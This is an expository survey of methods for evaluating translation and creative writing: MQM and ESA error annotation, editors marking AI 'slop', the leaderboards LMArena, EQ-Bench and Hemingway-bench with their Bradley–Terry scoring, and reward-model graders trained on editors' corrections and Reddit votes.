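MQM needs annotators who know its error categories, and they are expensive. Error Span Annotation (ESA) drops the categories. Annotators mark each error as major or minor, then score the whole segment from 0 to 100 with their marks still visible. ESA uses this overall score rather than a sum of the marked errors.

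Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on 13 English–German translations from WMT 2023, one of them human. The median time per paragraph was 29 seconds with ESA and 38 with MQM. The average of the annotators' individual medians was 34 seconds with ESA and 49 with MQM. The researchers report these savings as 23% and 32%. They paid the MQM experts twice as much per hour, so by the second measure an MQM annotation cost nearly three times as much as an ESA one.

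ESA, the faster method, ranked systems as well as a new round of MQM did. Each agreed with WMT's own MQM results on which system was better in 94.9% of the 78 pairs.

Kocmi and colleagues also report better agreement for ESA. The correlation of segment scores between two groups of annotators was 0.48 for ESA and 0.28 for MQM. That comparison is biased toward ESA, because the two MQM groups used different software and saw the translations in a different order. When the same annotators repeated the work two months later, ESA had a higher correlation than MQM on one measure (0.40 to 0.19) and a lower one on another (0.15 to 0.21).

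WMT now relies heavily on ESA. Professional translators used it for the 2024 test, according to *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), and the 2025 data include ESA annotations for 14 language pairs. *Pearmut* (2026), a paper on annotation software, cites the 2026 findings with the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". The word "contrastive" suggests that annotators saw several translations side by side.

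*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested showing annotators three English–Japanese translations at once instead of one. This cut the time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and the average difference between two annotators' scores from 20 points to 17. However, annotators also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9, so some of the time saved may reflect less thorough marking. The human translation came third of ten, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and a specialized translation model.

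### How much the marks agree

Annotators often disagree about where the errors are. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) measured their agreement with an F1 score, which is 0.5 if two annotators each mark four errors and two of those overlap. F1 between human annotators was 0.51 for MQM on WMT's 2023 data and 0.45 for ESA on the 2025 data, when an overlap of even one character counted as a match. Annotators agreed less on minor errors than on major ones, which is a growing problem because good systems differ mainly in minor errors.

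Agreement on total scores was also modest. For nearly all languages and types of text, Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing tentative conclusions.

Translations into Egyptian Arabic were an exception, with an alpha above 0.90. About 60% of them were in Modern Standard Arabic, so the annotators gave those 0. The high agreement came from this one obvious fault, so it is weak evidence of how well the annotators would agree on subtler ones. The four LLMs that Almaghout and colleagues tested gave the Modern Standard Arabic translations high scores, although the prompt told them to give 0 for the wrong variety of a language.

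The number of marks varies even more than their position. In the study by Kocmi and colleagues, WMT's MQM annotators marked 3.37 errors per segment, for an average penalty of 7.1 points, while the new MQM group marked 0.53 on the same translations, for an average penalty of 1.2. MQM scores from different groups of annotators are therefore not directly comparable, even though both groups ranked the systems in nearly the same order.

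Individual annotators differ too. Among Freitag and colleagues' six Chinese–English annotators, the harshest gave 79% more penalty points than the most lenient. The researchers allowed for this by having each annotator mark all ten translations of a document.

Reliable rankings take many annotations. Freitag and colleagues estimated that matching their full results closely (an expected tau of 0.9) takes 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English. They cite a rough estimate of $1 per segment for three annotators, which puts the cost per system at about $320 for English–German and $1,240 for Chinese–English.

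LLMs can mark errors more cheaply than professionals, but the evidence on how well they do it is mixed. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people reached an F1 of 0.43 on the MQM data and 0.30 on the ESA data, both below the human figures. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) reports an LLM evaluator that finds errors as well as experts do, at about a twentieth of the cost. But matching experts is a modest achievement if experts' annotations overlap as little as they did in Almaghout and colleagues' data.

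### Copy-editors marking "slop"

The same approach can be used on ordinary prose, where there is no source text to check against. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, studied "slop", a popular word for low-quality AI writing. They asked 19 people who work in fields such as writing, linguistics and language technology to define it, and grouped the answers into seven kinds of fault:

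- Density: many words and little information.
- Relevance: material that doesn't serve the question or topic.
- Factuality: false or misleading statements.
- Bias: one-sided claims, or no point of view where the text needs one.
- Structure: repetition and formulaic patterns.
- Coherence: poor organization that makes the text hard to follow.
- Tone: unnatural, wordy or needlessly complex language, or a style that doesn't suit the context.

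Three professional copy-editors, each with 15 to 30 years of experience, marked these faults in news articles and short answers to search queries. People had written some of the articles. The articles averaged 871 words, and each took an editor 10 to 15 minutes to mark. At $35 to $45 an hour, each editor cost about $6 to $11 per article.

Between pairs of editors, 64% to 80% of the text that one highlighted was also highlighted by the other. These figures probably overstate agreement, because the published procedure treats a passage that both editors left unmarked as perfect agreement. Also, one editor marked 12.6 passages per article and another only 3.7, and it is easy to overlap with someone who marks a lot.

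Before marking a text, the editors also said whether it was slop as a whole, and they barely agreed, with kappas of −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. Shaib and colleagues partly blame the low share of texts labeled slop, but at 36%, that share is far from the lopsided cases that distort kappa. An index designed for such cases was also low, at 0.07 to 0.21. Still, the label wasn't arbitrary, because texts with more marks were more likely to have it (a correlation of 0.63).

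GPT-5 did poorly with the same guide. It labeled 8% of the texts as slop, and its kappa with the editors was 0.01. In the results table, 14% of the text it highlighted matched the editors' marks, and it found 11% of what they had marked. (The running text gives these figures as 8% and 12%.) A much smaller model that the researchers trained on the editors' marks did better: 32% of what it highlighted matched, and it found 30% of what the editors had marked.

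Scores from an existing trained grader for writing quality correlated only weakly with the slop label, at 0.25 on news and 0.15 on search answers. No automatic score could match this label well, because the editors didn't agree on it. The grader's scores correlated more strongly, at 0.48, with the number of marks the editors made in news articles.

### Dull texts without errors

The main objection to counting errors is that it doesn't measure merit. "The bridge will close in March for eight months of repairs" and "Drivers will lose the bridge in March and get it back in November" both score 0 in MQM, the best possible score, though an editor may clearly prefer one. In WMT's 2023 English–German data, annotators marked no errors in 30.8% of the MQM annotations, while 5.2% of ratings on a 0–100 scale were perfect. As systems improve, more texts will tie at 0, much as the AI stories tied at 5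 when Llama 3.3 70B scored them.

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) argues that both MQM and ESA lean heavily toward accuracy, and finds that the ranking of systems changes with the protocol.

ESA's overall score helps a little, because its tutorial tells annotators to give about 70 out of 100 to a translation that has no marked errors but sounds unnatural. But the top of the scale stands for perfect meaning and grammar, so a witty translation can't score higher than a correct and natural one.

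The slop taxonomy treats dullness as a fault, mainly under density and tone. Editors can therefore mark a lifeless passage, but not reliably. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.17 for density and 0.01 for tone.

Professional annotators who mark errors may also penalize unusual writing less. Freitag and colleagues' study included an English–German reference translation that linguists had reworded as much as possible. WMT's original raters ranked it last of ten, while the MQM annotators ranked it third. The researchers suggest that raters who must point to an error are less likely to penalize a translation for not being literal. However, expertise alone may explain the difference, because the professionals who gave only an overall score also ranked it third.

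The stronger defense of error marking is that other people can check it. Anyone who reads French can compare "weeks" with the source and see whether it is wrong. A rater who only gives the paragraph 3 out of 5 leaves nothing specific to dispute. Marks also help annotators see why they disagree. After a trial round, Shaib and colleagues' copy-editors compared their marks and found that most disagreements were about terms and how much to label, not about which passages had problems. They could then agree on common rules.

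Checking the marks doesn't reveal errors that nobody marked. Kocmi and colleagues tested how often annotators miss errors by replacing part of some translations with random words. MQM annotators marked the random words 76% of the time. ESA annotators marked them only 56% of the time, although they gave the damaged version a lower score in 86% of cases. A developer who uses error marks should plant some known errors to estimate how many real ones the annotators miss. The developer should also ask people separately which text they would rather read.

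## Three leaderboards for AI writing: public votes, a model grader and professional writers

Counting errors can't show which of two error-free texts people would rather read. Leaderboards rank models by collecting many such preferences. The judges are members of the public on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), an LLM on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, and professional writers on Hemingway-bench, which the data company Surge AI runs.

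| | LMArena, creative writing | EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3 | Hemingway-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | whatever users ask for | 32 fixed fiction prompts | real requests and harder tasks, including business and everyday writing |
| Who chooses | any visitor to the site | a Claude Sonnet model | screenwriters, poets, copy-editors and other professionals |
| Time per choice | up to the user | one call to a model | "Hours, Not Seconds", according to its slogan |
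| Scoring | Bradley–Terry model | a related rating method that also counts the margin of victory | scores with ranges, formula not given |

### The Bradley–Terry model

Votes come in pairs, but a ranking needs one number per competitor. The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a strength, θ, and assumes that the chance of i beating j depends only on the gap between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

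If the gap is 0.45, the stronger side wins 1/(1 + e^−0.45), or about 61%, of the time. With no gap, each side wins half the time.

A program finds the strengths that make the actual votes most likely. Suppose A beats B in 61 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 61 of 100. A is then 0.45 ahead of B and 0.90 ahead of C, so the model predicts that A would beat C 71% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. If voters actually prefer C to A, no set of strengths can reproduce all three preferences, and the ranking will not show the conflict.

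Leaderboards often multiply the strengths by about 174 and add a constant, which gives scores like the Elo ratings used in chess. On that scale, a gap of 0.45 is 78 points.

*Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) compared 16 models on marketing ideas for 100 brands. 678 people who work in advertising and marketing judged 11,012 pairs of ideas without knowing which models wrote them. The scores of the best and worst models differed by only 0.45. DeepSeek Chat came first, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, trailed the others.

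The models may have differed more in creativity than this suggests. The ideas were under 50 words long, and some were under ten, so voters had little text to tell them apart. Careless votes also shrink the gaps, because a model's strength depends on how consistently people vote as well as on how good the writing is. If a model would win 80% of careful votes but half of the voters pick at random, it wins only 65%, and its lead in strength falls from 1.39 to 0.62.

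### LMArena and the votes of the public

LMArena's users vote on answers to their own prompts, and its creative writing ranking uses the votes on creative prompts. This ranking has the most natural mix of prompts of the three leaderboards.

The ranking may measure little that is specific to writing. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) compared creative writing rankings with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The correlation was 0.87 for LMArena and 0.77 for EQ-Bench, but only 0.47 for a third benchmark, in which LLM judges grade stories that must include assigned elements. A correlation of 0.87 means that MMLU-Pro scores predict about three quarters of the variation in LMArena scores for creative writing. A high correlation isn't a fault in itself, since good models tend to be good at many things.

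Voters also respond to length and formatting. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena at the time, describes a correction called style control. It adds four features to the Bradley–Terry model: answer length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages.

Log-odds that A wins = θ_A − θ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z measures how much the two answers differ on one feature, and each γ measures how much that difference sways voters. For length, z starts from this ratio:

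(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

A difference of 20 tokens gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. LMSYS then puts all four features on a common scale to compare their effects.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a γ of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit on the common scale is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer longer by that amount wins 56% of the votes against an equally strong rival. With style control, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th overall and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

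LMSYS warns that the correction may also remove credit that longer answers deserve. The larger problem for fiction is that none of the four features measures ornate prose, and stories rarely contain the headers and lists that the correction does count.

Surge AI argues that LMArena's users often spend only a few seconds on a comparison and so reward whatever makes a strong first impression. It gives the example of a character who sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair that was never there. Surge AI offers no timing data, but the concern is reasonable, because reading two 800-word stories at 240 words a minute takes nearly seven minutes and users can vote without finishing them.

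### Selective testing

A developer can also improve its position by choosing which results the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that LMArena let some developers test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. The researchers counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, which a developer can use to train models that voters like.

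LMArena replied that it invites every developer to submit models, and that the process isn't unfair to one developer because another chooses to submit more. It also said it made no sense to show scores for unreleased models that the public couldn't try.

The reply deals better with the first of two effects, which is luck. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores will then be about 20 points too high on average. That advantage disappears if the published score uses only votes cast after the developer has chosen a version.

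The second effect is real but limited. If the 27 versions differ, the developer can release the one that voters like best, and new votes will confirm its lead. The ranking then matches voters' preferences, but part of the lead comes from having tested more versions. An open invitation to submit versions doesn't help a small laboratory that can't afford to build 27 of them.

### EQ-Bench and its Claude judge

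EQ-Bench doesn't depend on volunteers, and scoring a new model costs about $10. *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*, a Japanese guide that quotes EQ-Bench's own documentation, describes the procedure:

1. The model answers each of the 32 prompts three times, producing 96 pieces.
2. The judge scores each piece by itself against a rubric, which gives a first estimate of the model's place.
3. The judge compares the model's pieces with those of its neighbors in the ranking. It picks a winner on each of nine criteria and shows the margin with one to five plus signs.
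4. A program turns the results into ratings, giving more weight to wide margins, and repeats the comparisons until the ratings settle.

EQ-Bench chose prompts that ask for things LLMs do badly, such as humor, romance, unusual narrators, and keeping track of where people are in a room. It did this because the judge could no longer tell the best models apart in the previous version.

Six of the nine criteria reward good characters, originality, writing quality, coherence, following the prompt, and atmosphere. The other three reward avoiding clichés, showy wordiness and needless metaphor. EQ-Bench cuts every piece to 4,000 characters to limit length bias and tries to reduce position bias.

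EQ-Bench's documentation lists several biases that the benchmark doesn't control for. The judge may favor its own writing, which matters because Claude models are on the leaderboard. It may also favor phrases that LLMs overuse, and it penalizes models that drift toward erotica. EQ-Bench warns readers that the scores reflect the judge's taste rather than their own.

EQ-Bench's *Judgemark*, an older test of how well models judge creative writing, measured self-preference and favoritism toward models of the same family. But the test included only 19 pieces per model, and EQ-Bench advised readers not to rely on these two measurements. A judge's Judgemark result also depended partly on how closely its scores matched LMArena's overall ranking. If EQ-Bench used this test to help choose its judges, agreement between EQ-Bench and LMArena is weaker evidence than it seems.

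Readers can't convert EQ-Bench's Elo-like ratings into chances of winning in the usual way, because EQ-Bench fixes DeepSeek-R1 at 1500 and a small model, ministral-3b, at 200. Fixing two models stretches or shrinks the scale, whereas fixing one would only shift every rating by the same amount.

A different judge might produce a different ranking. *POLARIS* (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash score ten models on EQ-Bench's test of longer stories, which names 12 qualities without describing what each score means. Agreement between the judges was 0.64, where 1 is full agreement, compared with 0.81 on another story rubric that did describe the scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro's own judgments also conflicted. It gave Claude Opus 4.6 a higher rubric score than GPT-5.4-mini (83.0 against 74.9), but when it compared stories in pairs, it showed a severe position bias and gave Opus a win rate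 of only 9%.

Researchers still use EQ-Bench. In November 2026, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) ran the standard version on newly trained models.

### Hemingway-bench and its professional writers

Surge AI launched Hemingway-bench with over 5,000 blind comparisons. The judges are writers on Surge AI's own platform who had earned high marks on hundreds of earlier writing and evaluation tasks. Each judge compared two answers, scored both for overall quality, and rated them on eight narrower qualities, including creativity, coherence, humor and whether the model understood what the person really wanted. The prompts include requests for bedtime stories, emails to landlords and a piece in the style of 1950s Beat poetry.

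When Surge AI launched *Hemingway-bench*, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 took the first three places. By August 2026, the leaderboard had 35 entries, and those three had fallen to 9th, 8th and 17th. Claude Fable 5 led with 1118 points (range 1097 to 1139), followed by Gemini 3.6 Flash with 1075 (1053 to 1097). Gemini 3.6 Flash's range overlaps with the range of every entry below it, down to a three-way tie for 12th, so the order of these entries means little.

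If Surge AI uses the usual Elo scale, Fable 5 would beat Gemini 3.6 Flash 56% of the time and the last-placed model, Nova 2 Pro, 89% of the time. The spread is much wider than in the marketing study, perhaps because a full story gives readers more to judge than a 50-word idea.

Surge AI sells human evaluation and training data, so it gains if AI developers distrust automatic graders and public votes. Its results may still be right, but its criticisms of the other two leaderboards need stronger evidence than a neutral party's would. It publishes the complete texts for some comparisons, so readers can judge those for themselves.

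### The Rita Mae Brown story

One prompt asked for a short story about moving from high school to college in the style of Rita Mae Brown, author of the novel *Rubyfruit Jungle*. Kimi K2 Instruct, which Surge AI says was second on EQ-Bench at the time, wrote about a young woman who leaves her rural home and falls for her roommate. The story's second sentence describes time as "like a hound circling a tree, nose to bark". Gemini 3 Flash wrote a plainer, comic story in which the narrator's mother packs the car with towels and unwanted advice. The narrator adds, "The towels were monogrammed. The advice was not."

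Surge AI says that several of its writers compared the two stories and all chose Gemini's. One counted four metaphors in the first five sentences of Kimi's story and called the effect "excessive to the point of parody". The same writer objected that the story strays from its subject by ending years later with a law degree and an ex-wife. The writer also said that the last paragraph repeats so many earlier images that it "sounds like gibberish", but credited Kimi with a fair imitation of Brown's voice.

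The EQ-Bench grader chose Kimi's story on seven of the nine criteria, with 28 plus signs in all. It chose Gemini's on the other two, avoiding wordiness and avoiding poetic overload, with three plus signs. So the grader detected the fault that bothered the writers, but gave it far less weight than they did.

Surge AI concludes that the grader erred because of the sheer number of literary devices. This is plausible, but one pair of stories isn't enough to show it, because the two also differ in plot, length and emotional range. A better test would be to remove most of the metaphors from Kimi's story, change nothing else, and see whether the verdict changes.

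The grader may also have read less of the story than the writers did. Kimi's story is nearly 5,000 characters long, and EQ-Bench's standard limit would have cut it off after 4,000, before the jump to "Years later". It would then have ended in the narrator's first December at college, without the later life or the confusing last paragraph. Surge AI doesn't say whether it kept the limit when it ran the grader. The grader would have seen the crowded opening either way.

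Kimi K2 Instruct ranked 33rd of 35 on Hemingway-bench in August 2026. The mix of tasks probably doesn't explain why it ranked differently on EQ-Bench, because Surge AI's writers found the model's business writing competent but its creative writing strained.

### How often the grader agrees with writers

Surge AI also claims that EQ-Bench's scoring agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time", which would be worse than tossing a coin. It doesn't say how many comparisons this covers or how it treated ties. The words "as little as" suggest that 43% is the lowest of several figures, which is often low by chance. For example, if a grader agrees with writers 55% of the time and is tested on ten kinds of writing with 50 pairs each, its lowest result will be about 44% on average.

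The 43% may also include writing that EQ-Bench wasn't designed to grade. In another of Surge AI's examples, a woman asks for a text message to end her relationship. The writers chose a short, direct message by GPT-5.2 Chat. The grader preferred a long letter by Nova 2 Pro with headings such as "Reasons Why", partly for its "clear organization" and partly for its world and atmosphere. That was a bad choice, but the grader's rubric is meant for fiction and doesn't suit a breakup text.

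Outside evidence suggests that LLM judges are weak on literary quality, but it doesn't show that they are worse than chance. ByteDance's *Beyond Correctness* (2025) collected 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese with human preferences. The texts in each pair were matched for length and factual accuracy, so a judge couldn't rely on either. On average, LLM judges picked the text people preferred 53.9% of the time.

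Bhat and colleagues adapted EQ-Bench's prompt and tested it on their marketing ideas. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the rank correlation with the professionals' ranking of models was 0.63 for deliberately wild campaign ideas, 0.33 for short insights and 0.24 for ordinary campaign ideas. With GPT-4o, the correlations were 0.57, 0.52 and 0.35, and with Gemini 2.0 Flash, none exceeded 0.30. These figures have wide margins of error because they cover only 16 models. The models were also so close in strength that noise in the professionals' ranking probably lowered the correlations.

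### Error or taste

Two professional writers may choose different stories because one of them read carelessly or because their tastes differ. More votes and better instructions reduce the effect of careless reading, but they won't make writers with different tastes agree.

Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Human Creativity Benchmark* that professional disagreement about creative work often reflects taste, and that averaging it away loses useful information. They had 28 freelance professionals compare and rate AI output at three stages of a project: first ideas, mockups and final corrections. All five kinds of work were visual (web pages, desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos), so the benchmark contains no stories or other prose. The paper reports 5,940 paired comparisons, though its list of released files gives 3,174.

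The professionals agreed more on whether an output followed the prompt than on whether it looked good. One reviewer called an advertising image "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap. The researchers used Kendall's W to measure how similarly people ranked the four models. W is 1 when all rankings are identical and averages 0.2 when five people rank at random. For advertising images, W rose from 0.35 at the first stage to 0.55 at the last, as reviewers focused more on things they could check, such as whether the type was legible. For web pages, it fell from 0.48 to 0.33. By the last stage, every model produced a page that worked, and reviewers more often gave personal preference as their reason.

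Hopkins and colleagues take this as a sign that choices depend on taste once the work is good enough. But ordinary error could produce the same fall, because mistakes of the same size change the rankings more when the pages are more alike. The reviewers' comments support the taste explanation, but people can give sincere reasons for a choice they would reverse a week later.

Asking the same people again would help to separate differences in taste from random errors. Suppose two writers judge 100 pairs of stories and agree on 60, then repeat the task after they have forgotten it. If they share the same taste and differ only through random errors, each will repeat about 60 of their own choices. If each repeats 95 but they still agree with each other on only 60, nearly all of the disagreement is stable, and taste is the likely reason.

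Surge AI doesn't report how often its writers agree with each other or with themselves. Its examples show that the writers don't always penalize ornate prose. One writer chose a comic horror story by Kimi K2.5, in which milk tastes "like tomorrow" at first and "like applause" at the end, and called it brilliant. The ornate style suits that story better than the college story, though another writer might have disliked both.

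A single Bradley–Terry score can't show such divisions. If 60% of readers always choose spare prose and 40% always choose rich prose, the spare writer leads by 0.41. The lead is the same if every reader chooses the spare writer 60% of the time. In the second case, a publisher could safely use the spare writer for everyone, but in the first, that would disappoint 40% of its readers. Separate rankings for different groups of readers can reveal such a split. In the marketing study, participants in Australia and the UK tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat, while those in the US favored OpenAI's o3, which ranked lower in the other two countries. The gaps were small, so some of this may be chance.

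## Graders trained on editors' corrections and readers' choices

A trained grader, also called a reward model, is a model, usually small, trained on past human judgments to output a quality score, much like COMET for translations. It can score a new story that nobody has read, which readers' votes can't do even though they can rank models. It costs far less than a panel, and its standard for good writing comes from people's judgments instead of a prompt.

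### From an edit to a label

Training a grader requires many pairs of texts in which one is known to be better. The usual method is to show people two answers by a model and ask which they prefer. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024) points out that both answers may be bad, and that they may differ in so many ways that the choice doesn't show what made one better.

The three researchers instead had 18 professional writers edit paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The writers corrected seven kinds of fault, including clichés, needless explanation and a lack of specific detail. For example, in a paragraph about someone waiting in a car, one writer kept "The rain intensified" and deleted "drumming out a rhythm that seemed to match the beat of my heart".

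An edited paragraph stays close to the original, and its editor presumably thinks it is better, so each edited paragraph supplies a preference without a separate vote. Other experts mostly shared these preferences and tended to rank the writers' edits first, edits by an LLM second and the unedited paragraphs last.

The collection, called LAMP, has 1,057 paragraphs with 8,035 edits in the 2024 paper and 1,282 pairs in a follow-up a year later. Each pair has quality scores from 1 to 10 for the paragraph before and after editing. The score for the paragraph about the car rose from 3.3 to 7.0.

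### Learning to choose and learning to score

For the follow-up, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained graders on 1,000 of the pairs. Each pair gives four training examples:

| Task | Text shown | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choose | original, then edited | second |
| Choose | edited, then original | first |
| Score | original | 3.3 |
| Score | edited | 7.0 |

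Training on each pair in both orders keeps the grader from learning to favor a position. In the scoring task, the penalty is the squared error, so if the edited paragraph's target score is 7.0, a prediction of 5.0 gives a penalty of 4 and a prediction of 6.0 gives a penalty of 1. A grader that scores texts can also choose between two of them by comparing their scores. It reads each text separately, so it can't have a position bias.

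The best grader was trained on both tasks. It was built on ModernBERT-Large, a model that turns text into numbers but doesn't generate text, and it did better than graders built on the far larger Llama 3.1 70B.

### The WQ benchmark

To test their graders, Chakrabarty and colleagues combined five sets of comparisons into the Writing Quality (WQ) benchmark:

| Set | Texts compared | Who decided which was better | Judgments |
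|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | paragraphs by award-winning authors and AI imitations | nobody (the author always wins) | 1,120 |
| Art or Artifice | *New Yorker* stories and AI stories | three experts | 144 |
| LAMP-test | AI paragraphs, with and without edits | three professional writers | 1,206 |
| Style Mimic | paragraphs by award-winning authors and imitations by writing students | nobody (the author always wins) | 300 |
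| LM Arena | AI answers to creative requests | the site's users | 1,959 |

Together, the sets contain 4,729 judgments, but four of the sets list every pair in both orders, so there are only 3,344 different pairs. In 30% of the judgments, no reader compared the texts, and the researchers assumed that the award-winning author's text was better. That assumption is probably right in most cases, but it rewards a judge for recognizing literary prose whether or not readers would prefer it.

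These were the results in 2025, as percentages of correct choices. The average gives each set equal weight.

| Judge | Average | Synthetic Mirror | Art or Artifice | LAMP-test | Style Mimic | LM Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained grader | 74.3 | 99.8 | 80.6 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 51.0 |
| Pangram (AI detector) | 65.0 | 100.0 | 72.6 | 56.5 | 47.3 | 48.4 |
| o3 | 64.3 | 67.7 | 85.4 | 41.4 | 67.5 | 59.6 |
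| GPT-4o with five examples | 54.3 | 39.5 | 68.8 | 40.3 | 67.3 | 55.5 |
| o1 | 51.7 | 25.8 | 67.4 | 39.8 | 68.7 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.0 | 31.5 | 54.9 | 39.2 | 47.3 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o | 40.9 | 7.5 | 56.2 | 37.8 | 47.7 | 55.4 |

Most of the general models averaged near 50%, but not because they were guessing. On Synthetic Mirror, GPT-4o chose the author's paragraph only 7.5% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It could tell the texts apart, but it usually chose the imitations, half of which it had written.

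Pangram's detector, which only estimates whether a machine wrote a text, got every Synthetic Mirror pair right, so a grader can score perfectly on that set just by recognizing machine prose. Excluding the set lowers the trained grader's average to 67.9% and o3's to 63.5%, which cuts the grader's lead from 10 points to about 4.

The grader does more than detect AI text, though. On Style Mimic, where people wrote both texts, it was right 67% of the time, compared with 47% for the detector. Outside Synthetic Mirror, its largest advantage over the general models was on LAMP-test, the set most like its training data.

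On LM Arena, the grader did no better than guessing. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that public votes are noisy, but noise can't fully explain the result, because the votes also contain a pattern that a grader can learn and that editors' corrections don't teach. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a grader that reached 65% on the LM Arena part of WQ. They used 60,000 pairs on many subjects, 12,000 of them with a person's written critique. A helper model turned the critiques into lists of points that a good explanation should cover, and the grader earned a reward for choosing correctly and a bonus for covering the points. With a reward for correct choices alone, it reached 62%.

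### Nine writers check the grader

Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested the grader on choosing the best of several revisions. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. Versions of the same models, trained on LAMP to edit, then produced 20 revisions of each draft, and the grader scored them. Nine professional writers ranked the draft, a random revision and the revision the grader scored highest, with three writers ranking each set.

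The favorite had an average rank of 1.58, the random revision 2.09 and the draft 2.26. The writers agreed with the grader 66% of the time overall, and 72.2% of the time when its scores for the two texts differed by more than one point. An individual writer agreed with it 55% of the time when the gap was half a point or less, and 80% when the gap was over three points. A developer can therefore trust the grader's preference only when the gap is large.

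The results show that the grader is useful for choosing revisions, but not that it chooses better than o3 would, because no general model chose revisions in this test.

### LitBench and Reddit votes

Professional editing is expensive, while Reddit's users vote on stories for free. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, built pairs from stories that users had posted in reply to the same prompt on the WritingPrompts forum. Early stories have more time to collect votes and longer stories tend to win, so the researchers set these rules:

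- Each story has at least 10 upvotes, and the winner's lead is at least a quarter of its own votes.
- The winner appeared after the loser, so it got more votes in less time.
- Across the whole set, the longer story wins about as often as the shorter one. Before this adjustment, it won 65% of the time.

This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing. The rules improved accuracy even though they reduced the amount of training data. A small grader trained on 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to posting times reached only 65% on the test. One trained on 1.03 million pairs without the length adjustment reached only 70% and was strongly biased toward longer stories.

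One type of grader gives each story a score, r, and learns by reducing this penalty:

Penalty = −ln[1 / (1 + e^−(r_winner − r_loser))]

The expression in square brackets is the Bradley–Terry formula, but the grader now computes each story's strength from its text, so it can score stories that have never been compared. If the grader gives the winner 2.0 and the loser 1.5, the penalty is 0.47. If the scores are swapped, the penalty is 0.97.

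This grader, built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, chose the more popular story 78% of the time. Another type of grader, trained to answer only "A" or "B", also reached 78%. Among the models not trained for this task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, at 73%, and Llama 3.1 8B did worst, at 58%.

People wrote the LitBench stories, so Fein and colleagues also tested the scoring grader on stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The grader picked the best and worst of 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 crowdworkers compared the two. The crowdworkers preferred the grader's best story 57% of the time and its worst 41%. That difference is small for a best and worst chosen from 64 stories, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

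### WritingPreferenceBench and ready-made graders

WritingPreferenceBench, the collection from *Beyond Correctness*, contains only AI texts. Twenty models wrote them in 51 genres, from poetry to product manuals, and 11 trained annotators scored them from 0 to 3. The collection includes a pair only if at least two of its three annotators agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by at least one point. The researchers matched the pairs for length, but the preferred English texts vary three times as much in length as the rejected ones, so the match can't be very close.

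Seven trained graders averaged 58.2%, a little above the LLM judges' 53.9%. This is a poor test of what training can do, because none of the graders had learned from these annotators, and one of them, AceMath, is a grader for mathematics. The published table also gives AceMath and another grader identical English results in seven of the eight groups of genres, which is probably a copying error.

RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a grader that writes out its reasoning before choosing, reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. *Beyond Correctness* concludes that judging style may require such reasoning. But the three graders that reason first averaged only about 65%, and when Fein and colleagues trained their "A" or "B" grader to do so, its accuracy fell from 78% to 72%. The 81.8% may also not carry over to other collections, since a larger RM-R1 model reached only 65% on LitBench and 59% on the LM Arena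 votes in Li and colleagues' tests.

### Why the same judge passes one test and fails another

Without special training, DeepSeek-R1 chose correctly 71% of the time on LitBench, 46% on WQ, and 49% in English and 52% in Chinese on WritingPreferenceBench. The model was the same, so the tests and their prompts must explain the difference.

Part of the difference in judges' results between the sets comes from who wrote the texts. A preference for machine prose severely lowers a judge's accuracy on Synthetic Mirror, which includes machine text, but has no effect on LitBench, where people wrote both stories. On Style Mimic, the other set with only human texts, o1 and o3 were right 68% to 69% of the time, close to the better judges on LitBench, but DeepSeek-R1 was right only 47% of the time.

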